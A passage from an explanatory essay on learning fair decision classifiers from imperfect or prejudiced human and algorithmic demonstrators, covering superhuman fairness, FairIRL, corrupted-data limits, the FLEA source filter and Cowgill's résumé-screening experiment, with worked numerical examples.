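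Noise also makes the demonstrators easier to beat. On Adult, post-processing for demographic parity beat 16% of demonstrations without the noise and 86% with it, even though its error rate rose from 0.212 to 0.227 and its demographic parity gap from 0.031 to 0.144. A high γ can therefore reflect bad demonstrators rather than a good classifier.

Some of the figures for Adult need caution. Without added noise, the method is reported to have beaten 96% of demonstrations on all four measures but only 94% on demographic parity alone, which is impossible if both figures describe the same comparison. The difference is one demonstration out of 50, so it hardly affects the conclusion. The results with added noise are more doubtful. In the first version by Memarrast and colleagues, from January 2023, all the methods' scores on these data differ from those in the published version, but the percentages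 of demonstrations beaten are identical, so it is unclear which scores the 86% and 66% go with.

In the published version, the rival methods also learned from data with flipped outcomes and groups. Memarrast and colleagues do not say whether their own classifier was scored against the flipped or the original outcomes during training. If it was scored against the original ones, part of its advantage on noisy data came from better labels.

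### Random flips are not prejudice

The 50 demonstrators came from running one algorithm on 50 random samples, so they differed by chance, whereas the people in the motivating example differ in what they think is fair. The tests do not show how often one classifier could satisfy both a reviewer who wants equal approval rates and another who wants equal error rates.

The added noise also differed from prejudice, because flipping 20% of outcomes at random makes two groups look more alike. If 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffended, the recorded rates after flipping would be 50.6% (0.8 × 51 + 0.2 × 49) and 43.4% (0.8 × 39 + 0.2 × 61). The difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 7, and flipping group memberships shrinks it further. A prejudiced record-keeper would probably add false reoffences mainly to one group, which could widen the difference. The experiments don't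 test that case, and Memarrast and colleagues state that their method assumes well-intentioned demonstrators.

They also point out in a footnote that a dataset without added noise may still contain errors. Every score in the tables uses the original outcomes as the ground truth, so a classifier would score better for reproducing a mistake in them.

### Learning the demonstrator's trade-off instead

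Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to keep the demonstrator's trade-off and use it elsewhere. They imagine a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness. If we could work out from its past decisions how much weight it gave to accuracy and to each kind of fairness, we could train a classifier with the same priorities for another university. Their method, FairIRL, assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a weighted sum such as

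w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × demographic parity gap − w₃ × equal opportunity gap.

*Equal opportunity* is the half of equalized odds that concerns qualified people: they should have the same chance of a "yes" in both groups.

FairIRL summarizes the decisions of the demonstrator and of a random classifier with the same 12 numbers, including accuracy, three fairness measures and the approval rate in each group. It finds the weights on these numbers that best separate the two, then builds the best possible classifier for those weights. It adds this classifier to the comparison and finds new weights that separate the demonstrator from all the classifiers so far. These steps repeat until the remaining difference is small or starts to grow, which took fewer than 15 rounds on the Adult data.

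The demonstrator had to decide without knowing the outcomes. If FairIRL could use those outcomes, it could build a perfect classifier, and the demonstrator's honest mistakes would look deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require the classifier to treat people with the same recorded characteristics the same way, whatever their outcomes.

The FairIRL experiments also used algorithms as demonstrators, and ran 25 trials with each of the four. On the Adult dataset, this time with race as the group, FairIRL gave a high weight to demographic parity when the demonstrator was built for it, and likewise for equal opportunity. For three of the four demonstrators, its classifiers' fairness scores were closer to the demonstrator's than those of a model trained only to copy the decisions. Copying was slightly closer for the fourth, an algorithm that limits the prediction error in each group.

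The weights also worked on new data. Blandin and Kash learned them from income predictions in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. On most measures, these classifiers came closer to demonstrators trained in Mississippi than copies of the Massachusetts decisions did. Blandin and Kash also applied weights learned from Adult to a dataset of Boston housing districts, where the task was to predict whether property values were above the median. A copy of the Adult decisions can't be used there because it needs data about people, not districts. With FairIRL's weights, the classifiers for two of the four demonstrators performed much like those demonstrators trained directly on the Boston data, while the other two matched less closely.

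Superhuman fairness cannot transfer a trade-off like this, because it doesn't infer the demonstrators' trade-off. But FairIRL depends more on the quality of the demonstrator's decisions. Blandin and Kash warn that if the demonstrator is biased, their method may learn the bias. Several sets of weights can also explain the same decisions, and weights that give the same results on the old data may give different results on the new data. If FairIRL were given the decisions of reviewers A, B and C together, C's poor decisions would again affect the result, because FairIRL is designed to match the scores of all the decisions it receives.

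### Human demonstrators

Memarrast and colleagues planned to test superhuman fairness on human decisions, but no such test seems to have appeared. The closest evidence comes from a simulated moon landing, studied by Shah and colleagues. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, which holds that people often settle for a result that is good enough instead of seeking the best. We rarely know what a particular person would accept, but if a machine does at least as well as that person's own attempt on everything they care about, they should accept the machine's attempt too. Minimising subdominance is therefore a way to make a machine acceptable without finding out anyone's threshold.

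Shah and colleagues had non-expert players land a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The players scored 173 on average. The main version of the researchers' method, trained on the players' attempts, averaged 193, while all the rival methods scored below zero, but the other four versions of the method scored between −487 and 6. When software provided the demonstrations, which averaged 113, four of the five versions scored about 267. Three of those four had scored below the human players when trained on the players' attempts.

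Shah and colleagues note that human demonstrations often mix several strategies and have irregular noise, which makes them harder to learn from. This is a reason to be careful with the Adult and COMPAS results, where all the demonstrators were algorithms. The landing experiment also had an agreed score, which loan and parole decisions lack.

People may also act on values that the chosen measures leave out. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who were training an AI played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. The participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have increased their rewards. The researchers conclude that people often build their biases into AI, but the participants may have valued fairness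 more than the money. A machine judged only on earnings could beat them by accepting every offer, including the unfair ones they gave up money to reject.

Ziebart's group has since paid more attention to real differences between people. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine can match or beat the demonstrators' average and still fail to support their different aims. They compare whole distributions of results under many possible definitions of a good result. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to systems trained on users' rankings. Methods for training such systems usually assume that all users want the same thing and that their rankings differ only because of noise, so they optimise for the average user. The new method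 is meant to improve the results for every user.

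## Demonstrators who do not mean well: low bars, hostile aims and corrupted data

Superhuman fairness assumes that the demonstrators mean well. If they don't, as Memarrast and colleagues concede, a classifier can beat them on every measure and still treat a group badly. Suppose three reviewers and a machine have decided the same 200 applications, half from group A and half from group B:

| | Error rate | Demographic parity gap |
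|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer Q | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Reviewer R | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Machine | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In each group, 60 of the 100 applicants are qualified. The machine accepts 60 people from group A, 55 of them qualified, and 30 people from group B, all of them qualified. It therefore makes 10 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B. Its error rate and its gap are both lower than every reviewer's, so γ is 1, its highest value. But the machine rejects half of the qualified applicants from group B, compared with one in twelve from group A.

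A much better machine may be possible. If it judged group B as well as it judges group A, its error rate would be 0.10 and its gap would be 0. But with slopes fixed at 20, training will not improve the machine further, because it already beats every reviewer by the required margin of 0.05 on both measures and the penalty is therefore zero.

### The pressure that remains

Some pressure remains if the method refits the slopes during training. Take one measure and one demonstrator, whom the machine beats by a lead of d. The method chooses the slope α that minimizes

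[1 − αd]₊ + λα

where λ sets the small charge on steep slopes. Each unit of slope takes d off the first term and adds λ to the second. If d is larger than λ, it pays to raise the slope until the first term reaches zero, which happens at α = 1/d. This leaves

minimum penalty = λ/d.

A larger lead always lowers the penalty, so there is some reason to shrink the gap further, but that reason weakens quickly. Doubling the lead halves the penalty and cuts the benefit of each further improvement to a quarter.

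In the example, reviewer P has the smallest parity gap of the three reviewers, and the machine's gap is 0.10 smaller than P's. If λ is 0.01, P alone determines the parity penalty, which is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. Closing the machine's gap completely would lower that penalty to 0.025, but tying with even one reviewer on errors carries a penalty of at least 0.33. So if the machine could close its gap only by letting its error rate rise to P's, keeping the gap would give it a lower total penalty.

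### One prejudiced reviewer among honest ones

Most panels are probably more mixed than this. In the earlier example with reviewers A, B and C, the machine had an error rate of 0.19 and a parity gap of 0.08. Now add a fourth reviewer, again with slopes of 20:

| Fourth reviewer | Error rate | Parity gap | Error penalty | Parity penalty | γ for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 2/3 |
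| Prejudiced and inaccurate | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Prejudiced and accurate | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0 | 1/2 |

Like C, the inaccurate reviewer has no influence on training, so the machine doesn't change, but γ rises from 2/3 to 3/4. With ten such reviewers, γ would be 12/13, or 92%. An agency that wanted to justify a mediocre system could therefore get a better figure by including its worst decisions in the comparison.

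The accurate reviewer affects training only through the error rate. Cutting the error rate by 0.01 now lowers the sum of the penalties by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same reduction as from cutting the parity gap by 0.01. With a second such reviewer, the same cut in the error rate would lower the sum by 0.6. These reviewers never reward the machine for a larger gap, but they push it towards accuracy where accuracy and parity conflict.

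If the two groups are the same size, a prejudiced reviewer can have an error rate of 0.15 and a gap of 0.50 only if the recorded share of qualified people differs between the groups by at least 20 percentage points. That difference may be real, or it may come from the same prejudice, if the reviewer or like-minded colleagues recorded who was qualified.

Some harm doesn't show up in the penalty. A reviewer could accept equal shares of groups A and B, leaving a parity gap of zero, but refuse everyone in group B who comes from one immigrant community. If none of the chosen measures covers that community, neither the reviewer's treatment of it nor the machine's adds to the penalty. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is "oblivious" to any kind of fairness outside the chosen measures.

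### Why a hostile reviewer doesn't get what they want

Memarrast and colleagues partly answer the problem of bad intentions with a guarantee that covers only people who never object to an improvement on the measures. If one set of decisions is at least as good as another on every measure, such a person must not consider it worse. These people will prefer a γ-superhuman classifier to the human decisions with probability at least γ.

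A reviewer who wants group B to do worse falls outside the guarantee. Suppose the prejudiced and inaccurate reviewer dislikes errors but likes a large gap, with a cost of

error rate − 0.5 × parity gap.

The reviewer's own decisions score 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, and the machine's score 0.19 − 0.04 = 0.15. Lower is better for this reviewer, who therefore prefers their own decisions, although the machine is better on both measures. Memarrast and colleagues suggest that their method may therefore make it harder for people who seek bad outcomes for specific groups to succeed.

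This is an advantage over methods that infer what the demonstrator wanted and then pursue it. FairIRL, for example, can put a negative weight on group B's approval rate, which favors approving fewer people from that group. Blandin and Kash found that their classifiers sometimes scored better on fairness than the demonstrators they learned from. With a hostile demonstrator, a similar effect could produce a classifier that discriminates more than the person did, and someone could then use the same weights in another city.

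The reply doesn't help with reviewers P, Q and R, though. Their decisions are still the standard the machine has to beat, although it isn't designed to produce the gap they may have wanted.

### When consistency looks like skill

Another way to deal with bad demonstrators is to give them less weight. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assign each demonstrator a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 and assume that

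P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/(number of possible actions).

A demonstrator with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. The method's input includes neither the best policy nor each demonstrator's skill, so it estimates both together by searching for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable.

This method works well when poor demonstrators are merely clumsy. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance game where only one of ten software demonstrators was competent, it scored 0.91 and ordinary copying scored 0.18. A second test used recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of better and worse operators, the method averaged a 66% success rate, against 62% for its strongest rival. A third test used online chess players, divided into five bands by rating. The method was not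 given the ratings, but its skill estimates put the bands in the right order, although they ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

But the scale runs from perfect to random, so it can't represent a demonstrator who is skilled and hostile. In a yes-or-no decision, a demonstrator with ρ = 0 still gives the right answer half the time. Someone who refuses nearly every qualified applicant from group B is right about those applicants much less often than that.

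In an invented example, three of five reviewers are honest and give qualified applicants from either group the right answer 80% of the time. The other two are hostile: they are right about 98% of applicants from group A and refuse everyone from group B. If most of the cases come from group A, skill levels of 0.6 for the honest reviewers and 0.96 for the hostile ones fit the records. A model that copied all five equally would approve 48% of qualified applicants from group B. With the skill weights, the best-fitting policy approves only 34%, because the hostile reviewers' good record in group A gives them extra influence in group B.

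Beliaev and colleagues' method can also let skill vary with the situation, but in this example that makes things worse. If the method estimates skill separately for group B, the best fit is that refusal is always correct, the two hostile reviewers are perfect and the three honest ones are guessing. It then approves nobody from group B, even though most of the reviewers usually approve qualified applicants.

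The method finds the best policy only if the demonstrators behave as the formula assumes, and Beliaev and colleagues want future work to consider faults other than noise. A related definition of good data also leaves out such faults. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) calls a dataset good if a robot trained on it ends up in the same situations as its demonstrator, and reports that robots often did worse when people acted less consistently. This standard is sensible when everyone is trying to put the nut on the rod. In lending, it would favor a reviewer who always refuses group B over an honest one who hesitates, because the first is easier to imitate.

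### When the records are false

The hostile reviewers discussed so far only made decisions. In superhuman fairness, a person who can also falsify outcomes or group memberships has more power, because the method uses those records to score everyone.

In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, the officers' error rate was 0.20 and the machine's was 0.17. The officers had refused ten good payers from group B. Nobody can check what refused applicants would have done, so an officer could record all ten as people who would have defaulted. Those ten mistakes would then count as correct refusals, and the officers' error rate would fall to 0.15. If the machine had approved five of the ten, those approvals would now count as mistakes and its five refusals as correct, so its error rate would stay at 0.17. The machine would no longer dominate the officers, even though no decisions had changed and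 only 5% of the records were false.

Computer scientists study this danger with a model called *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. An imagined adversary has the same small chance of controlling each record, and can replace any record it controls with anything. The adversary knows the learning method and all the other data, but can't choose which records to control. A defence that works against this adversary also works against careless clerks who spoil the same share of the records at random. It may fail against someone like the officer in the last example, who chose which ten records to falsify.

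Even without any fairness requirement, there is a limit to what a learner can withstand. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives it as

m < ε/(1 + ε),

where m is the corrupted share and ε is the error rate that the learner has to guarantee whatever the data look like. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the corrupted share must be below about 4.8%. To guarantee 1%, it must be below about 1%.

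Fairness is more fragile than accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that for any learning method there are problems in which the adversary has at least an even chance of increasing both the error rate and the demographic parity gap. If s is the smaller group's share of the population, the increases over the best available classifier are at least

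extra errors = m/(1 − m)

extra gap = m/(2s(1 − s)(1 − m)),

as long as m is small compared with s. In other problems, the adversary can add a gap of m/(2s) without costing the classifier any accuracy. With 2% of the records corrupted, the formulas give:

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap, with 0.02 extra errors | Extra gap, with no extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
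| 5% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last column is the most worrying because people tend to notice when a system makes too many mistakes, but a large gap in an accurate system can go unnoticed for years. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that this is especially likely where an organisation doesn't collect people's group membership when it uses the system, for example to protect privacy.

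The proof uses two populations that differ only in some rare kinds of people. One classifier is more accurate and fairer in the first population, and another is better in the second. The adversary can make the data from the two populations look exactly alike, so whichever classifier the learner picks will be wrong for one of them. More data can't help, because the new records come from the same corrupted mixture.

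These are worst cases, and an ordinary lending dataset may be much less vulnerable. Konstantinov and Lampert also found an upper limit on the damage. Given enough data, a learner that minimizes a weighted sum of its errors and its gap does no worse on that sum than a fixed multiple of these amounts, whatever the adversary does.

### Why small groups are most exposed

A fairness measure compares rates calculated within each group, so a false record has more effect in a small group. Suppose an adversary controls 200 of a lender's 10,000 records, and 5% of the other 9,800, or 490, are from group B. If the adversary labels all 200 false records as group B, they make up 29% of that group's 690 records and could shift its measured approval rate by up to 29 percentage points. In group A, the same 200 records would be only 2% of the total.

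Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the general limit on this change as

m/((1 − m)r + m),

where r is the group's true share of the population.

Equal opportunity is even more vulnerable to corrupted data, because it depends only on the qualified members of each group. If half of group B would repay, its qualified members make up 2.5% of the population. For problems of that kind, Konstantinov and Lampert's corresponding formula gives an extra gap of at least 0.41, about twice the figure for demographic parity.

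### The choice of fairness measure

Konstantinov and Lampert's learner has to pick from a fixed list of classifiers. If false records make the best one look unfair, the learner may have to switch to a very different one. Blum and colleagues allow a smaller adjustment. With some probability, the classifier ignores its usual answer and gives a random one, at a rate that the learner can set separately for each group. They then ask how much accuracy the adversary can take away from a learner that must satisfy a fairness measure exactly on the corrupted data:

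| Fairness requirement | Worst loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to m |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √m |
| Equalized odds | Substantial, however small m is |
| Predictive parity (among approved people) | Substantial, however small m is |

For demographic parity, the loss is of the same order as with no fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, ignoring constant factors, corruption of 1% can reduce accuracy by 10%, and corruption of 0.01% can reduce it by 1%. The last two results apply when one group is very small.

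Demographic parity does well because adjusting a small group's decisions changes few decisions overall. In the example with 10,000 records, correcting the apparent approval rate changes at most 29% of the decisions in a group that makes up 5% of the population, or about 1.5% of all decisions. Overall accuracy therefore drops very little, but people in group B bear almost all of the loss. Blum and colleagues recognise that overall accuracy can stay high even when almost all useful information about the smaller group is lost.

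Equal opportunity is harder to protect, and Blum and colleagues compare the difficulty to finding a needle in a haystack. Suppose a classifier approves 95% of the qualified people in a small group, and a few false records make this look like 100%. Random refusals could bring the apparent rate back down to 95%, but they would mostly affect people the classifier had judged correctly. Approving every qualified person in the large group as well may reduce accuracy less, even though it means accepting more unqualified people there.

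With equalized odds, the adversary can push both of the small group's error rates to almost any level, and the learner then has to match them in the large group. Predictive parity fails in a similar way. If the small group is about the size of the corrupted share, false records can make its outcomes look like coin tosses, so that only half of its approved members appear qualified. The learner then has to make its approvals in the large group equally unreliable, so corrupting 1% of the records could ruin the decisions for nearly everyone.

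These results don't carry over directly to superhuman fairness, which has to produce smaller gaps between groups than the demonstrators did, rather than eliminate them. But two of its three fairness measures are equalized odds and predictive rate parity, so anyone using it with records they don't trust should check how much those scores depend on a few cases from a small group.

### Removing bad sources

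Konstantinov and Lampert's limits apply to a single dataset of unknown quality. Lenders and hospitals often collect records from several branches, and comparing the branches can reveal a corrupted one. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, use this to filter the data before training. For every pair of sources, their method adds up three numbers:

- the largest difference between the two sources in the measured accuracy of any one classifier
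- the largest difference in the measured demographic parity gap of any one classifier
- the difference in the proportions of the two groups.

Suppose two of five sources are corrupted. FLEA measures the distance from each source to its second-closest neighbour and keeps the three sources with the smallest distances. The three honest sources are close to one another. The two corrupted sources may closely resemble each other, but then the second-closest neighbour of each is an honest source. Corruption large enough to do damage makes that distance large, so FLEA drops the source, while a corrupted source with a small distance is safe to keep.

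Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA on four standard datasets, using gender to define the groups. They split each dataset into five sources and corrupted two of them in ten different ways, such as swapping the groups or the outcomes, and also ran a control with no changes. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness across all these tests, where fairness is 100 minus the demographic parity gap in percentage points:

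| Dataset | Fair training without a filter | With FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 66.2 accuracy, 77.6 fairness | 70.2 accuracy, 97.9 fairness | 70.3 accuracy, 98.2 fairness |
| COMPAS | 63.1 accuracy, 78.9 fairness | 65.9 accuracy, 94.5 fairness | 66.2 accuracy, 96.2 fairness |
| Drugs | 60.0 accuracy, 72.3 fairness | 64.3 accuracy, 92.6 fairness | 64.4 accuracy, 93.6 fairness |
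| German credit | 58.0 accuracy, 78.7 fairness | 65.9 accuracy, 93.4 fairness | 67.3 accuracy, 94.4 fairness |

Without the FLEA filter, a method designed to produce fair decisions left a gap of 22 points on Adult. FLEA cut the gap to 2 points, almost as good a result as knowing which sources were honest. An older filter that compares sources only on accuracy raised accuracy on Adult to 69.3 but left fairness at 77.6. Training a separate classifier on each source and combining their predictions by vote helped on Adult and COMPAS, but was less fair than using no filter on the other two datasets.

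FLEA also worked when sources differed for reasons other than corruption. In US census data divided into 51 sources by state, it kept fairness at 99.4 with 20 corrupted sources, compared with 73.4 without the filter. With 25 corrupted sources, fairness with the filter fell to 94.2. The mathematical guarantee holds only for much smaller differences between sources. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, honest sources must differ from the target population by less than 0.6 percentage points.

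FLEA works only if the source of each record is known. Once the files are merged, no method can give the same guarantee. Adding clean data lowers the corrupted share but doesn't eliminate it. If a file were 2% corrupted, doubling its size with honest records would lower the share to 1%. Where the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, Konstantinov and Lampert's formula would still give an extra gap of 0.10 with no extra errors.

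The guarantee also requires more than half of the sources to be honest. This assumption is reasonable for sabotage but poor for prejudice, which many people in a profession may share. If three of five bank branches mark down group B in the same way, they will resemble one another, so FLEA will keep them and discard the two fair branches. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating how much of the data is corrupt by having a trusted authority check a small random sample. In a bank like this one, the authority would have to come from outside the branches and have evidence other than the branches' records.

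## A résumé-screening experiment: how inconsistent recruiters let a model correct their bias

People don't always act on their prejudices. A recruiter who usually passes over graduates of little-known colleges may interview one on a quiet afternoon, and the company then finds out how that graduate does. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), the Columbia University economist Bo Cowgill treats such lapses as accidental experiments. His model shows how inconsistent recruiters must be before a system trained on their records can correct their bias. He also ran a field experiment with a résumé-screening system at a large company.

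### The model

A recruiter has to choose one of two candidates for an interview. The stronger candidate would pass with probability p₁ and the weaker one with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but gets an extra satisfaction b from choosing the weaker type, perhaps out of prejudice against the stronger candidate's group. There is also a random influence η, such as the weather or a sports result, which favours the stronger candidate on some days and the weaker one on others. The recruiter picks the stronger candidate if

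r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b.

The share of decisions in which this happens is q. Cowgill mainly studies recruiters whose bias keeps q at or below one half. The noise can also come from differences between recruiters if the company assigns applications to them randomly.

An engineer then trains a model on the company's records, which show each candidate's type and whether the candidate got an offer, but not who had an interview. The label is therefore a mixture of decision and outcome: a zero can mean that the candidate failed, or that the recruiter never gave the candidate a chance. With enough data, the model's score for each type approaches the share of that type who got an offer:

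- stronger type: q × p₁
- weaker type: (1 − q) × p₀

The company now interviews whichever candidate has the higher score, every time. It picks the stronger one only if q × p₁ is larger than (1 − q) × p₀, which means that

q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁).

If the pass probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, q has to be above 0.4:

| q | Score of stronger type | Score of weaker type | Recruiters' picks who pass | Machine's picks who pass | Machine agrees with recruiters |
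|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 60% | 50% |

If recruiters are biased and perfectly consistent, no stronger candidate ever gets an offer, so the model gives the stronger type a score of zero and copies the recruiters exactly. At q = 0.30 the model does worse than the recruiters, because it keeps their preference for the weaker type but removes the lapses that had let in some stronger candidates. At q = 0.45 the recruiters still prefer the weaker type, but they let in enough stronger candidates for the model to learn how well that type does, and it chooses the stronger type every time.

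### How much inconsistency is enough

The threshold is lower when the candidates differ more. The recruiters need to choose the stronger candidate only 20% of the time when the pass probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but 48% of the time when they are 0.6 and 0.55.

Cowgill sometimes says that large biases need only a little noise to correct. That is right if a large bias means one that makes the company miss a lot of good candidates, but not if it means a strong prejudice. A stronger prejudice lowers q, so it takes more noise to get q back above the threshold. If the random influences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation has to be about four times the recruiter's net preference for the weaker candidate, b − r × (p₁ − p₀), for q to reach 0.4, but only about 1.2 times for q to reach 0.2.

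Some bias remains in the scores even above the threshold. At q = 0.45, the stronger type's score is 1.23 times the weaker type's, although its members are 1.5 times as likely to pass. When candidates are closer in quality, this bias can make the machine choose wrongly. If the favoured candidate had a pass probability of 0.55 instead of 0.4, with q unchanged, the weaker candidate would score 0.30 and the stronger one 0.27. The ratio of the scores is correct only at q = 0.5, when recruiters choose at random. Since companies employ recruiters to do better than that, Cowgill doesn't expect real hiring records to remove bias completely.

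The model also gives a reason to be careful with training data from experts. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own specialities. Their decisions may be better on average but still make worse training data, because experts seldom try anything outside those specialities.

This assumes that the noise is unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that 40% of the candidates in the less favoured group pass with probability 0.8 and the others never pass, while everyone in the favoured group passes with probability 0.4. Recruiters can identify the good 40% from information on the résumé that is missing from the data, and they choose the less favoured candidate only in those cases. Their picks pass 56% of the time. In the records, their good judgment looks like inconsistency with q = 0.4, and the scores are 0.32 for the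 less favoured group and 0.24 for the other. The machine therefore always chooses the less favoured group, and only 32% of its picks pass.

Cowgill's model also leaves out recruiters who sabotage the data to protect their jobs.

### Why a good fit can be a warning sign

The last column of the table shows how often the machine would make the same choice as the recruiters. At q = 0.30, it agrees with them 70% of the time but lowers the pass rate, while at q = 0.45 it agrees only 45% of the time but raises the pass rate by 11 percentage points. As at St George's, a test of agreement would favour the harmful machine.

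Cowgill concludes that engineers who avoid projects where their models fit past decisions poorly will miss the projects where a model could correct the most bias. Testing the model on new cases doesn't solve this problem if the same recruiters decided those cases too.

High agreement is harmless if the recruiters are noisy but unbiased. If they choose the stronger candidate 80% of the time, the machine's choices match theirs in 80% of cases and raise the pass rate from 56% to 60%, much as Goldberg's models improved on his psychologists. Low agreement isn't a sign of quality either, because a coin toss would match any recruiter's choice half the time.

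### What a negative weight shows

The weight that software gives a trait, which people worried about bias often ask to see, does not show how replacing recruiters with the software would affect people with that trait. That effect depends on how the recruiters treated the same people. In Cowgill's model, the weight on belonging to the stronger type is the difference between the two scores. At q = 0.45 the weight is only 0.05, but switching to the machine raises that type's chance of an interview from 45% to 100%.

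The weight and the effect point in the same direction when there are only two types, but they may not when there are several traits. Suppose candidates need 60 points for an interview, and recruiters take off 15 points if nobody at the company has referred the candidate, while the machine takes off 5. A candidate who would otherwise have 70 points gets 55 from the recruiters and 65 from the machine. The machine's weight on lacking a referral is negative, yet this candidate gets an interview only because of the machine. Removing the machine's penalty might be better still, but going back to the recruiters would be worse.

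### The field experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers at one location. The company's screening system was trained on several hundred thousand earlier applications. These had the same kind of label as in the model, with 1 for an applicant who got an offer and 0 for everyone else. The system used only information from the résumé, with more than a million features that included degrees, former employers and how often words such as "served" appeared.

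About 40,000 people applied over roughly a year. The system estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer, and a lottery split these applicants into two halves. One half got interviews automatically. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, without knowing what the system had recommended. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the database made it look as though a recruiter had chosen every interviewee.

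In the group with normal screening, about 50% got an interview. The automatic interviews raised this to about 80%, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn, mostly because they had found other jobs. The additional 30% are the people the machine would interview and the recruiters would reject. Nobody can identify them individually, because the recruiters' independent opinion of people in the automatic group is unknown, but their pass rate follows from the difference between the two groups:

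pass rate = (increase in share with an offer)/(increase in share with an interview).

This came to 37%. With 400 people in each half, it corresponds to about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers.

Cowgill's summary compares these machine-only candidates with those the machine and the recruiters both approved. The machine-only candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer. They were 18% more likely to accept the offer, and 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated, perhaps because other companies had overlooked them too. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. The company didn't reward staff for these numbers, and colleagues reviewed all new code, so engineers had little reason to inflate them.

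The machine also chose more people to interview than the recruiters would have chosen from the same 800. When Cowgill limited it to the same number of interviews, its advantage grew.

Recruiters changed their minds easily when they knew the machine's assessment. Among applicants who hadn't withdrawn, they agreed with the machine on 60% when they couldn't see its assessment and 85% when they could. Their own ratings on a five-point scale somewhat predicted who would pass, but added nothing once Cowgill took the machine's score into account.

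### Who gained, and what remains uncertain

The gains came mainly from unconventional candidates: graduates of less prestigious colleges, people without a referral or previous experience, and people with unusual qualifications. Cowgill's introduction also lists women and racial minorities. Interviewers rated the machine's candidates higher on cultural fit and leadership, but no higher on general aptitude. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a newer field experiment, likewise suggests that an AI assessment detected soft skills that recruiters missed.

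Cowgill says that the largest effects came from candidates whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as his model predicts. This is the most important link between the theory and the experiment, but the 2020 draft doesn't show the evidence. Its sections on the role of noise and on differences between groups of candidates have headings but no text. The summary gives an 18% higher acceptance rate, while the results section gives about 15% and still has "X%" in place of figures in its comparison of pass rates. Cowgill's 2026 CV doesn't list the paper among his selected publications or his papers under review.

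The randomisation is a strength because it reveals outcomes for people whom recruiters would have turned away. But the lottery only added interviews, so it could not show what would happen if the machine also rejected people the recruiters wanted, as it would if it replaced the recruiters. The results also come from one job at one company, which had no fixed number of places and made an offer to everyone who met its standard.

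A short formula that approximated the model kept 70–90% of its productivity gain, so the recruiters' main failing was giving the wrong weight to a few facts. This recalls Dawes's finding that judges' weights were not worth copying, although Cowgill thinks it might have been impossible to find the right weights without building the large model first.

### Exploring on purpose

Recruiters' lapses are an inefficient way to learn, because nobody chooses them to fill gaps in the records. They also stop once a machine takes over. In the example with q = 0.30, the machine would never interview another stronger candidate, so new data could never correct its mistake.

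A company can instead deliberately try out unfamiliar candidates. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters invited about 5% of applicants to a first interview, and the company hired about 10% of those invited.

Li and colleagues trained their models only on interviewed candidates and predicted whether each would be hired. They rejected the kind of label Cowgill studied because using it conflates a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Training only on interviewed candidates removes Cowgill's threshold. In the two-type example, the pass rates in the training data would be 0.6 and 0.4 whether q was 0.45 or 0.05. Some inconsistency is still necessary, since at q = 0 the training data would include no stronger candidates,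 and at very small q the estimate would be based on only a few people.

Their ordinary supervised model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

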